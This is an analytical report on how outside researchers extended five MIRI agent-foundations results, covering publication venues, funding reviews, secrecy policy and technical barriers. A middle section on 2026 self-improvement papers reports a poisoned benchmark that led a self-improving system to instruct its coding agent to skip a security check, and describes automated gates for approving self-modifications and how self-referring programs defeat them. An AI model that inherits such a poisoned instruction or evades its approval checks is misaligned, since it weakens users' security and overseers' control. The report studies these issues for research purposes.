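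Löb's proof works for any operator that obeys a few rules, as long as the language contains a sentence that refers to itself in the right way, so one can replace "provable" with "known". S5 has the axiom "if I know φ, then φ is true", so an agent it describes would then know every sentence, true or false. The standard logic of belief lacks that axiom, but it has one saying that the agent doesn't believe a contradiction, and Löb's theorem then implies that the agent does believe one. Ahrenbach proposed two combined logics of knowledge and belief that avoid these results. He was unwilling to give up the axiom that whatever one knows is true, so the obvious axiom to weaken is introspection, which says that if one knows something, one knows that one knows it.

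Much depends on whether these logics need the self-referring sentence. Ahrenbach argued that people can understand such sentences, and that game theorists already use self-reference to define common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The first argument holds up better. The second is weak because the definition of common knowledge never puts the sentence being defined under an "if" or a "not", whereas Löb's sentence, "if I know this sentence, then φ", refers to itself under an "if". Logicians have long used S5 with common knowledge without contradiction.

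Ahrenbach cites the 2013 tiling paper for the obstacle's name and its relevance to AI. He takes the logic from Löb and from Raymond Smullyan, who had already studied reasoners who think about their own beliefs. Ahrenbach's logics include no agent that builds another, and his theorems don't depend on the tiling paper. This outside work is therefore at step 1, though the interest behind it clearly came from agent foundations.

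### Self-modification without proofs

A rival line of work addresses the same problem without formal logic. In 2016 Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter studied an agent that can rewrite both its way of choosing actions and its utility function. They showed that a perfectly rational agent will keep its goals if it foresees the effects of a rewrite and judges them by its current utility function. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise because the agent knows the value of each possible future and never has to rely on a proof it hasn't checked.

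Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent is only nearly rational. Tětek was at the University of Copenhagen and Sklenka at Oxford, and the paper is an outside extension of the 2016 result. At each step the agent receives a utility between 0 and 1, and it multiplies the value of anything t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is below 1. An ε-optimizer may choose any action whose value falls short of the best by no more than ε. In the worst case, the value it has lost by step t is about

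min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ) ),

where 1/(1 − γ) is everything there is to lose. They compared this with agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function or slightly wrong beliefs. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the most an agent can have is 10, and the worst-case losses, up to a constant factor, are:

| Imperfection | Step 1 | Step 21 | Step 41 | Step 61 | Step 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
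| Imperfect choices | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 5.6 | 10 |
| Wrong utility function | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wrong beliefs | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The growth comes from discounting. A loss of 5.6 that starts sixty steps from now has a present value of only 0.01, so the agent may accept a rewrite that causes it. An agent with slightly wrong knowledge still chooses perfectly given what it believes, and it refuses any rewrite that it expects to make things worse.

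Tětek and colleagues assumed that the agent can rewrite anything at any time, that nobody corrects it, and that it is separate from its environment. They made the last assumption for convenience and cite Demski and Garrabrant on the difficulty it hides. If an agent is part of its environment, there may be no clear line between changing itself and changing the world. The tiling agents are part of their world, but they mostly aim to reach a threshold rather than maximize. Tětek and colleagues' agents do maximize, but they face none of the logical problems of reasoning about a world that contains them.

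### The self-improvement papers of 2026

By 2026, engineers were building AI systems that rewrite their own prompts, tools and code. Whether to accept the next version had become a practical question, and several papers that year addressed it.

The one closest to the tiling problem is by Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, most of them at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. They study a gate, a program that reads the current agent p and a proposed replacement q and always answers "accept" or "reject". They proved that no gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Let p be a program that outputs 0, let outputting 1 count as better, and let q be a program that asks the gate about itself:

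1. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is no better than p, so the gate has made a mistake.
2. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. It is better than p, so the gate has missed an improvement.

Contrary uses this trick to defeat any predictor by doing the opposite of what it predicts, and Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program like q exists. Moser and colleagues also showed that finding one improvement in a list of proposals is no easier than judging each of them. Random gates fail too, because a program can run through all the possible coin tosses and take the majority answer. Hiding the gate's code may stop someone from finding the bad q, but q still exists. The theorems cover only automatic gates, so they don't apply to a gate that asks a human.

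The guarantees hold again if the gate runs each of a limited number of proposals for a limited time and judges them only on those runs. The trick then fails because the gate takes longer to run than q's time limit, so q can't run the gate first and still finish in time. But the time limit also lets the gate accept updates that make the agent solve fewer tasks. Suppose the first agent solves ten tasks, all too slowly to count. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one of the slow tasks and unable to solve another. After five accepted updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the agent can solve at any speed has fallen from 10 to 5.

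Moser and colleagues mention tiling agents, the Löbian obstacle and Vingean reflection only when they discuss related work, so this is step 1. They describe their own method as classical diagonalization, and a Lean formalization accompanies their three main theorems. They also discuss the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, ten years before the tiling paper. It rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. A gate that requires such a proof never accepts a bad update if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many good ones, because a program can list all the provable improvements but no program can list all the real ones. This argument doesn't need Löb's theorem, because the gate uses a fixed proof system and never has to approve another gate like itself.

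Another paper from October, *L3M* (2026), describes a system for agents that extend themselves with new code. It places itself in an older operating systems tradition that includes proof-carrying code, where whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe, and a small checker verifies the proof. The user has to trust the checker but not the supplier. That works well until someone replaces the checker, which is the case that worried Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

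The survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, cites the tiling paper but bases its framework on Tom Mitchell's textbook definition of machine learning. Pu and colleagues call self-improvement recursive when a system also revises and reuses the procedure that governs its later improvements. They rely on tests rather than the proofs that tiling agents use, but the testing so far is limited. They report that a review found 26 studies claiming to have improved an improvement procedure, and only four of these compared the old and new procedures from the same starting point with the same budget.

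Three months earlier, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) had engaged with the Löbian obstacle more directly. It treats the obstacle as one of two formal barriers to recursive self-improvement and cites the probabilistic reflection of Christiano and his co-authors as a partial way around it. It uses the tiling paper to show that exact self-verification is blocked, and the rest of its argument takes a different approach, settling for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

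Far more researchers have therefore taken up the problem than the method, although some would have met the problem anyway. Schmidhuber had his own version in 2003, and the engineers of proof-carrying code had part of it even earlier. Pu and colleagues describe a case in which a poisoned benchmark led a self-improving system to tell its coding agent to skip a standard security check on websites. Later versions inherited the instruction and kept it through further training on a clean benchmark. Pu and colleagues recommend keeping final approval, permissions and the power to undo changes where the system can't modify them. An engineer who follows this advice never has to build a checker that can approve its own replacement, which is the only task that would need the tiling results.

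## How much of the difference comes from where the work was done and published?

Researchers at or near one small nonprofit produced all five results, and they released several of them outside journals and conferences. One explanation for the uneven uptake is that outsiders built on work they found in places they already read or heard about from people they already knew, and its content hardly mattered. If so, results that first appeared in academic venues, or had academics among their authors, should have attracted more outside work than the others.

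### First venues

MIRI started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years it mostly wrote and held events about the dangers of AI. According to a 2016 review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, MIRI took its present name in 2013 and made technical research its main activity. It published much of that research itself, even the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), which came out as a technical report.

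| Result | First appearance | Authors' affiliations | First extension by outsiders alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling agents | Draft posted online, 2013 | Yudkowsky at MIRI, with Herreshoff | Weaver, 2013 |
| Löbian cooperation | Preprint, January 2014 | None listed; the six authors include Yudkowsky | Oesterheld, 2019 |
| Reflective oracles | Workshop proceedings, 2015 | Fallenstein and Taylor at MIRI, Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley | Meulemans and colleagues, 2025 |
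| Quantilization | Workshop paper, 2016 | Taylor at MIRI | Everitt and colleagues, 2017 |
| Logical induction | MIRI working paper, 2016 | All five at MIRI | Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024 |

None of the five first appeared in a journal or at a major AI conference, so they all began at a disadvantage. The differences between their starting points don't match which results outsiders went on to extend. Reflective oracles had the best start. Fallenstein and colleagues published a five-page version of their longer paper in a volume from Springer, an academic publisher. One of the volume's editors, Wiebe van der Hoek, had studied programs that condition their moves on each other's. A year later Leike and colleagues presented their solution to the grain of truth problem at Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a leading conference. But nobody outside the original circle extended the oracles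 without an insider's help until 2025.

A single MIRI author introduced quantilization at a workshop, and outsiders extended it about a year later. MIRI researchers released both the tiling draft and the logical induction paper. Weaver replied to the tiling draft within months, but it took eight years for outsiders to build on logical induction without MIRI researchers. There is no sign in these five cases that venue makes a large difference, but five cases are too few to show that it makes none.

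### The reviews of 2016

A better test would be to have qualified outsiders read the work regardless of where it was published. Open Philanthropy did something close to this before deciding how much money to give MIRI. It asked for MIRI's best recent results and received five from the previous 18 months. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student reviewed the papers, as did four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer there, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought the research mattered. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

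Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, sent in forecasts of the external reviews beforehand and later published the forecasts in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016).

| Work | External reviewers | Soares's forecast of a "good" review | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection in the theorem prover HOL | 1 | 10% | Technically impressive, according to the reviewer |
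| Inductive coherence, on probabilities for mathematical sentences | 2 | 20% | One reviewer was not excited by the problem but liked the general area; the other was "not extremely impressed" |
| Learning from feedback with unlimited delays | 2 | 8% | One found gaps in a proof; the other thought the conclusions added very little |
| Optimal predictors, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy | 2 | 25% | Very mixed |
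| Logical induction, not yet written up | 0 | None given | Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after a presentation |

Open Philanthropy concluded that the work as a whole was nontrivial but unimpressive, with the HOL paper as the main exception. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

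The set included only one of the five results in this report, in an unpublished form that no external reviewer saw. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, to judge what an additional hire might contribute. It also wanted to avoid papers that Christiano had co-written, because he was one of its advisers. That ruled out Löbian cooperation and the original oracle paper. MIRI had also offered the grain of truth paper, which Soares thought had at least a 40% chance of a good external review, but Open Philanthropy left it out. The reviews are therefore better evidence of what academics thought of MIRI's papers than of the quality of the five results.

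Responses to two of the papers suggest one disadvantage of working outside a university, which is that experts put off by unfamiliar notation are unlikely to extend the results. The paper on delayed feedback dealt with a problem that specialists in online learning, the study of algorithms that predict as data arrive, had already worked on. One of them complained that it reintroduced their framework with unclear notation. Soares answered that the paper's problem differed slightly from theirs, but he admitted that its notation was more unusual than it had to be, since its authors were not "natives to this subfield". A reviewer of the paper on inductive coherence wrote that the MIRI papers they had looked at came from smart people with "no real computer science sensibilities".

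Soares accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that neither of the two papers on uncertainty was very compelling by itself. They were interesting because their methods turned out to conflict. One paper gave a simple way to respect logical relations between sentences, such as never giving two incompatible claims probabilities that add up to more than 1. The other gave a simple way to learn from patterns, such as how often a digit of π is a 5. Trying to combine the advantages of both methods led to logical induction. Soares also defended MIRI's choice of problems. MIRI looked for questions that established methods suit badly, hoping that some would be easy with an unusual approach, and he thought such questions were "often an awkward fit for academia".

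The HOL paper shows that gaining experts' support was not enough either. Its co-author Ramana Kumar knew the theorem prover well, and the paper appeared in the proceedings of a specialist conference. But Kumar and MIRI did all the follow-up work that Soares described in 2016, and it was going slowly because HOL itself needed development.

### Money, and one enthusiastic reader

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year despite "strong reservations". It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Its staff made the smaller grant because they were unsure of their own assessment, valued researchers with different views, and credited MIRI with describing early on the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. Part of the money was to thank MIRI for the time it had spent on the review.

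In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and was regarded as outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy said that it would not normally make such a grant because of one review, and most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical. By then it had also made more grants in the area, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

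Logical induction therefore had the strongest recommendation of the five results and the money to develop it, but outsiders extended it later than they extended Löbian cooperation or quantilization. The anonymous reviewer's enthusiasm led to funding for more work at MIRI, which did not necessarily encourage work elsewhere.

In a 2017 memo, Dewey gave about a 10% chance that a mature version of this research would significantly help people build safe AI. One reason for his doubt was that it had won fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than he would expect if it were very promising. He thought MIRI's distance from universities and its unusual way of writing might explain some of this, but probably not most. The 2016 reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and found some of the work new and impressive, which would have been less likely if style alone had put them off.

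Dewey also made two comparisons, which point in opposite directions. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had taken up other topics MIRI proposed, including how to specify what people value and how to build an AI system that accepts correction, and were publishing on them. But few professional philosophers had become advocates of MIRI's work on decision theory, which Dewey believed was a significant advance in philosophy, and he was inclined to blame social dynamics and poor communication for that.

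The comparison with the Berkeley topics seems more useful here. The same institution, with the same reputation and habits of writing, produced some ideas that academics adopted and others that they mostly left alone, so its position can't explain the difference. The example from philosophy does show that good work can lack advocates, but Dewey was counting supporters of a research agenda, and people can extend a theorem without supporting the agenda behind it.

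In October 2016 Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, answered a question about MIRI's publication record. He called logical induction a good example of work that was both useful research and likely to start academic collaborations, and thought reflective oracles were plausibly another. He considered optimal predictors useful research but poorly suited to building academic relationships. He wrote that MIRI planned to publish more at leading conferences but, as a nonprofit, saw no reason to subject itself to academia's pressure to publish.

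### Research that MIRI kept to itself

Two years later MIRI went much further. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless someone explicitly decided to release them. He wrote that MIRI was in a hurry and wanted to spend its time on research instead of explanation, and that half-formed ideas were of little use to other people. He added that a clearer understanding of how to direct an AI system might also show someone how to build a more powerful one. He also wrote that MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas for fear of where publication might lead, and that they reported thinking more freely when they worked in closed rooms and at closed retreats.

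Soares expected the drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess new researchers and to raise money, and would hear less from visitors and scholars elsewhere. Outsiders who cared about the same problems would find it harder to collaborate, which he called "a real cost and not worth dismissing".

All five original papers were already public, so the policy could hide only what came after them. Its effects would have differed greatly:

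- Tiling agents probably lost the most. Soares mentioned that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the problem and that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". In a fundraising post, MIRI described its recent public results as relatively small beside this forthcoming paper. It doesn't seem to have come out. Anyone who took up the problem after 2018 knew that a solution might exist but had no access to the method.
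- Logical induction lost explanation. Its open questions were large and vague, so a newcomer needed help from its inventors in finding something manageable, and MIRI had just made explaining its work a lower priority.
- Reflective oracles may have lost some time. Outside interest had already gone quiet after 2016, so the policy can't have caused the silence, though it may have prolonged it.
- Löbian cooperation and quantilization lost little. Critch and Carey, who had done the most to develop them, went on publishing after they left MIRI.

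The policy also affected the people best placed to develop the tiling and oracle results in public. Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares had done much of the work on tiling, and Fallenstein was the first author of the paper on oracles. All three had moved to the new research, which they would not discuss publicly. It grew out of their ideas, and Fallenstein had begun its forerunner around 2015. Soares judged in 2020 that the new research had largely failed.

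MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that its new top priority was public communication and policy. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem (how to give advanced AI the right goals) in time. At the end of June it parted with its Agent Foundations team. According to MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, the leadership had considered changing the team's focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, and decided against both. Bensinger explained in the discussion that the leaders were not hopeful enough about agent foundations to keep supporting it, although he thought it was good that the research existed.

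In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that the decision to leave had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and that grant applications and job hunting had taken up more since. Former team members and their supporters set up a network to give the field a new home, but it raised little money.

The 2024 decision could have hurt only the results that people at MIRI were still developing. Scott Garrabrant, the first author of the logical induction paper, was on the team. So was Demski, who worked both on tiling and on the theory of choice that logical induction inspired. Demski and two co-authors still published tiling results in 2025, so the tiling work probably lost only months of his time. People elsewhere were already developing the other three results. Much of the outside work on Löbian cooperation and reflective oracles has appeared since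 the team left MIRI, so the 2024 decision poorly explains the differences between the five results.

### Clearer concepts as the aim

Soares argued against judging MIRI by its following. Its theoretical work aimed at what he called "deconfusion", meaning that people could think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He wrote that a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and now somebody could. He cared more about that change than about any theorem or algorithm in the logical induction paper. Machine learning researchers didn't use the theory, but he had never intended them to.

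He added that AI had no venue for papers reporting that their authors had become a little less confused about something. The clearer idea usually sounds obvious once someone states it. He apologised that his own academic papers explained poorly what he had been confused about.

This is a fair reply to a critic who dismisses logical induction because it has no applications. It is a weaker reason not to care about uptake, because Soares's own examples from the history of science depend on other people. Michael Faraday filled notebooks with observations of electricity and magnetism, James Clerk Maxwell turned Faraday's intuitions into a few equations, and physicists could then build on them. Soares also stressed that one person can pass clearer concepts to another. A later researcher posing a new problem in the manner of an old one is about the best evidence that this has happened. By that measure,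 the 2023 theory of choice modeled on logical induction is a success for deconfusion.

Yudkowsky had said something similar before the 2016 reviews, in an email that Soares published with his reply. He thought most of the benefit came from stating problems so crisply that people could see they were open, and that simple ideas would win over future graduate students. The 2018 policy gave up much of that benefit for speed.

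Others have argued that the subject itself puts people off, wherever it is published. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) wrote that it is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Mathematicians can prove theorems about whatever interests them, and scientists test theories against observations. Altair wants to understand powerful agents as real things, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical, and he can't think of an experiment that would help. He compares this to the theory of computation, much of which Alan Turing worked out before anyone had built a general-purpose computer.

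In a long critical reply to Altair's essay, a commenter argued that people are agents of a sort and that current AI models are easy to test, so a theory that explains nothing about either is unlikely to be right about future machines. They also doubted the comparison with Turing, since computation may be unusual in having such a neat mathematical theory. Altair's account may explain why agent foundations as a whole has stayed small, but it explains less about the five results, because some of them fitted an existing category quite well. Carey could run experiments on quantilizers, and a game theorist can read the FairBot theorem as ordinary game theory.

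### Getting in from outside

People who tried to join the field met more practical obstacles. Chris Leong, writing as a newcomer, listed several in *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* (2022). MIRI seemed to have stopped its internships and workshops, and it published much less. The field had no equivalent of getting a paper accepted, which gives a beginner expert comments and some credibility. Someone who trained in machine learning and then failed in safety research could take a well-paid job in industry, but knowledge of agent foundations was of little use elsewhere. The most likely way in was to save three to twelve months of living expenses and study alone.

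One person who replied to Leong blamed the kind of research involved. They argued that the field had no agreed methods, skills or standards, so nobody knew what to teach, and that MIRI's past internships and workshops had produced few new theorists. In their view, researchers had to learn to invent a paradigm, and ordinary training would select the wrong people. Another commenter, who favoured agent foundations, disagreed. This commenter had urged MIRI to set up something like a doctoral apprenticeship but had met little interest, and pointed out that many academics already worked on closely related mathematics. At one conference session on AI safety, the agent foundations table had drawn two people, while almost all of the other dozen or so tables were full.

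The reply about paradigms gets Kuhn partly backwards, since he thought students learn from solved problems. FairBot and the quantilizer are solved problems of a suitable size, and a field can teach them before it has agreed on anything larger. MIRI's decision not to run a regular course is therefore a plausible reason why few outsiders learned to use any of the five results. But because it applies to all five, it explains the small amount of outside work overall better than it explains why some results received more than others.

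### One institution, different outcomes

Institutions seem to have affected when outsiders built on a result, mostly through individuals. Leike worked on the oracles at the same Australian university where part of Everitt's team extended quantilization. Critch took Löbian cooperation with him to Berkeley, Weaver had been at a MIRI workshop, and Wyeth mentored Kusum. Wyeth's grant and Kusum's fellowship came from organisations other than MIRI.

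Personal contact therefore explains more of the difference than the venue where a result was first published. But people who already like a result are more likely to seek out its authors, so some of the apparent effect of contact may be due to the result's content.

Bensinger's forecast was eventually right about both logical induction and reflective oracles. Logical induction led to a collaboration with academics, on the 2023 theory of choice, but only several years later. Reflective oracles had already led to one when he wrote, and their largest outside extension came nine years later. He left out Löbian cooperation, but that wasn't a mistake, because he was giving examples rather than ranking all of MIRI's work. Still, someone who judged by MIRI's own enthusiasm in 2016 would probably have overlooked it, and it has since drawn more varied outside work than logical induction has.

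Personal contact also doesn't explain the work of Duclaux and colleagues, who had no evident tie to MIRI. All their new theorems about bounded programs start from a published paper and its list of open problems.

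## Do prerequisites, academic links, open problems or room for small papers explain the difference?

If Duclaux and colleagues needed only a published paper, perhaps outsiders mostly extended the results that were easiest to work on without contact with the original researchers.

Joan Fujimura, a sociologist who studied cancer researchers at work, asked a similar question about laboratories. In 1987 she argued that scientists choose "do-able" problems, which require three levels of work to fit together: the tasks in a single experiment, the staff and equipment of a laboratory, and the wider world of colleagues and funders who want the answer. Fujimura (1988) then described how cancer biologists adopted a theory and the methods for testing it as a package. The theory was that certain genes, called oncogenes, cause cancer, and the methods were recombinant DNA techniques.

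### Scoring the five results

To extend a theoretical result, an outside researcher has to understand it, find a question that colleagues care about, and be able to finish the work. Prerequisites, academic links, open problems and room for small papers cover most of these requirements. Each factor gets a score from 0 to 2, with higher scores meaning an easier start for an outsider.

- **Background** is what a reader must know before proving anything new. A score of 2 means that a first course in probability is enough, 1 means one specialist subject such as provability logic, and 0 means several at once.
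- **Academic question** measures whether a field had already asked. A score of 2 means that researchers outside MIRI's circle had published the question, 1 means that they had discussed the same worry without settling on a question, and 0 means neither.
- **Open problems** get a 2 if there are several and two strangers would agree on whether a proposed solution worked. A single such problem scores 1, as do several that ask for an improvement of no stated size. Requests for a better theory score 0.
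- **Room for small changes** gets a 2 if a newcomer can change any of several assumptions, one at a time, and get a new question worth a paper. One or two such assumptions score 1, and none scores 0.

| Result | Background | Academic question | Open problems | Room for small changes | Extensions by outsiders alone | Furthest step by outsiders alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Löbian cooperation | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
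| Reflective oracles | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Quantilization | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Logical induction | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Tiling agents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The count of extensions excludes mixed teams and forum posts. Löbian cooperation has four: *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018; in print 2019), which introduced ε-grounded FairBot; Oesterheld's 2022 note; Berns's Lean library; and the work of Duclaux and colleagues. Meulemans and colleagues extended reflective oracles, as did Kusum. Everitt and colleagues extended quantilization, and the 2022 paper on power-seeking used it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extended logical induction, and Weaver extended tiling.

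Dated citation counts would make a useful extra column, but MIRI's publication list and DBLP, a computer science bibliography, show only where the papers appeared. Search engines keep running totals, which don't separate passing mentions from real use.

The last column hardly separates the results, because outsiders reached step 3 (posing a new puzzle modeled on the old one) with four of the five. The number of extensions separates them better, though it is a crude measure because a thirteen-author theory counts the same as a short note.

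### Background

The background a result requires does not determine how often outsiders extend it. If it did, they would have extended quantilization most often, and reflective oracles and logical induction least often. Taylor's main proof about quantilization takes two steps and no advanced mathematics, yet outsiders have extended Löbian cooperation twice as often. The existence proof for reflective oracles needs a fixed-point theorem in infinitely many dimensions, yet outsiders have extended reflective oracles as often as quantilization.

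Logical induction fits the prediction better. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)* is an unfinished guide to read alongside the full paper, meant to fill in "a lot of assumed math background". An index of forum posts on the theory of Garrabrant and colleagues includes two more long explanations, one from 2021 and one for software engineers from 2022, six years after the result appeared.

Many logical induction proofs show that the market has some property by describing a trader that would profit if it didn't. The proof must also show that the trader runs fast enough, that its orders vary continuously with prices, and that its losses are limited in every plausible world. In one proof by Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader copies another trader's orders from a second market, which has a larger record of theorems. The copy falls short of the original by at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, or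 at most a dollar overall, which hardly matters if the original trader's profits are unlimited. Each step is elementary, but a newcomer has to keep all the conditions in mind at once.

The scores measure how much effort a result takes for someone new to the mathematics, but few of the people who extended these results were new to it. Hutter and his co-authors had worked for years on AIXI and Solomonoff's method, so reflective oracles required little new background. Weaver already had a logic of assertibility when he read the tiling draft. How close a result is to what some active group already knows probably matters more than how difficult it is. Easy results also have a disadvantage, since people can reinvent them without giving credit, as happened with best-of-N sampling.

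### An existing academic question

Philosophers and logicians had been studying logical omniscience for decades before 2016. In epistemic logic, an agent knows whatever is true in every world it considers possible, so if those worlds all obey ordinary logic, the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. *A nonstandard approach to the logical omniscience problem* (1995) calls the problem "well-known" and proposes letting the worlds obey a weaker logic. The agent can then miss ordinary consequences of what it knows, though it still knows every consequence that follows under the weaker logic.

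In 2017 Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI brought logical induction to epistemic logicians by publishing a fifteen-page version, with "logical non-omniscience" in its title, at a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge. It doesn't seem to have led any epistemic logician to extend the theory. One likely reason is that, although the questions look similar, epistemic logicians mostly ask what an agent knows at a given moment, while the guarantees for a logical inductor concern its prices in the long run.

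Reflective oracles have a partly similar history. Fallenstein and colleagues presented them as a foundation for classical game theory, and Leike and colleagues used them on the grain of truth problem, which economists had posed in 1993. But the later extensions came from people who study ideal learning agents, who had their own reason to care because the same problem arises when two AIXIs share a world.

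No field had already asked a question that quantilization could answer. The forum post *Another view of quantilizers* connects quantilization to Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In the post's example, a paperclip factory's output usually tracks how useful the factory is to its owner, but a factory that made an extreme number of paperclips would probably harm other things the owner values. Economists know the law well, but it is a warning, not a problem they could solve. The tiling problem was related to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and to the logic of provability, though no field had asked it in that form.

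Outsiders extended quantilization more often than logical induction, although only logical induction answered an established question. Researchers may no longer be working on an old question in a form that the new result fits. Löbian cooperation had better luck, because program equilibrium was a small, clearly defined subject and Oesterheld began publishing on it four years after the FairBot paper.

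### Problems with a recognizable answer

Patrick LaVictoire, announcing the FairBot paper of Barasz and colleagues, mentioned "(many) open questions". Most were not very precise, since they concerned things like the right definition of the best modal agent. On that evidence, Löbian cooperation would have scored 1 in 2014. It scores 2 because Critch and colleagues published ten open problems in 2022. Oesterheld's first extension came before that list, so the work could be extended without one.

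The ten problems are better evidence for precision, because they share one paper, one field and one set of authors. Duclaux and colleagues at least partly answered every question about a particular match between two programs, as well as the question about a bounded PrudentBot. The six they did not answer mostly ask for a better method. Their tools may partly explain this pattern, since they suit matches, but they do so because a match has a definite outcome that a computer can check.

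Precise problems have not always led to a series of papers. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a formal system could be reflectively coherent, and Weaver showed within months that it could not, which closed that route. Everitt and colleagues ended their paper with four questions about quantilization, each starting from a theorem, but outsiders do not seem to have published answers to any of them.

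The work on reflective oracles shows that outside researchers can extend a result without getting their problems from the original authors. Leike and colleagues took theirs from Kalai and Lehrer, and Kusum took one from Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane. Wyeth and colleagues returned to Kalai and Lehrer's original question and also supplied a class of strategies that the work on Self-AIXI had assumed. Each problem had been clearly stated before anyone applied reflective oracles to it.

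Logical induction has had no list of open problems of its own or supply of them from elsewhere. The question about it that seems most like a puzzle, about mutual dominance, appeared as two words on a slide.

### Room to change one thing

Open-source game theory is unusually easy to vary, because anyone can write another program and ask how it plays. Duclaux and colleagues wrote CupodTrollBot, which cooperates unless its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's. It cooperates with DupocBot, but DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, within its own budget, that CupodTrollBot's search for a match will fail. Whether it can depends on an open question about proof lengths, which also leaves unsettled how the bounded PrudentBot plays against itself. The question belongs to proof complexity, an established field, where Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed only that ruling out contradictions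 in proofs of up to n symbols takes at least n^ε symbols, for some ε above 0.

Duclaux and colleagues also dropped the assumption that each program reads its opponent's exact code. Instead, they gave each program probabilities over the programs it might be facing. A rule called the transparency map determines how much those probabilities reveal about its opponent, and a designer could choose this rule. In practice, an AI system may be able to query another without seeing inside it, or may know only that both come from the same company.

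DupocBot needs only a small change to play this game:

1. For each program it might be facing, it searches for a proof that the program would cooperate if it knew that it was facing this version of DupocBot.
2. It adds up the probabilities of the programs that pass.
3. It cooperates if the total reaches a chosen threshold, and otherwise defects.

The new version can lose, since the real opponent may be one of the programs that failed the test.

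They proved that if each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, such information doesn't change the outcomes of pure equilibria, in which nobody randomizes. These outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. Testing a program on known inputs allows such replacements, because its owner can change how it behaves on every other input.

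They also ran an experiment with eight programs. With full transparency, the equilibria fell into three groups. Both players always cooperate in the first group and always defect in the second. The third is a single equilibrium in which both cooperate 11 times in 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of them. They then simulated populations in which successful programs become more common, and every run with these eight programs ended in full cooperation. With partial transparency, cooperation rose as the programs could learn more about each other, except in narrow ranges where they knew little.

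Changing one assumption therefore led to a definition, a theorem and an experiment. *Robust program equilibrium* had used the room for small papers differently. Oesterheld noticed that his program resembles tit-for-tat and showed how to turn strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs that play a single round and keep the strategies' properties.

Quantilization also leaves plenty of room for small papers, and people at or near MIRI used some of it. In the forum post *When to use quantilization*, Carey changed only the set of hidden rewards that an agent must guard against. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, also a forum post, extends the idea to an agent that makes a series of decisions in a world with finitely many states. The agent's best policy needs to depend only on the current state, and it stays the same over time if the agent discounts the future at a constant rate.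 A program can find this policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing of this kind is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The result generalizes a case that requires independent costs, which Taylor's million-minute trading program doesn't have. The theorem looks like one a conference would accept, so a lack of small papers to write can't explain why outsiders have published so little on quantilization.

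Logical induction leaves less room for small papers, because even a modest-looking simplification can break a basic law of probability. If shares paid only when a proof appeared, the market would be pricing whether a sentence is provable, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh observe. When a sentence and its negation are both unprovable, neither share would ever pay, so the two prices would no longer have to add up to $1.

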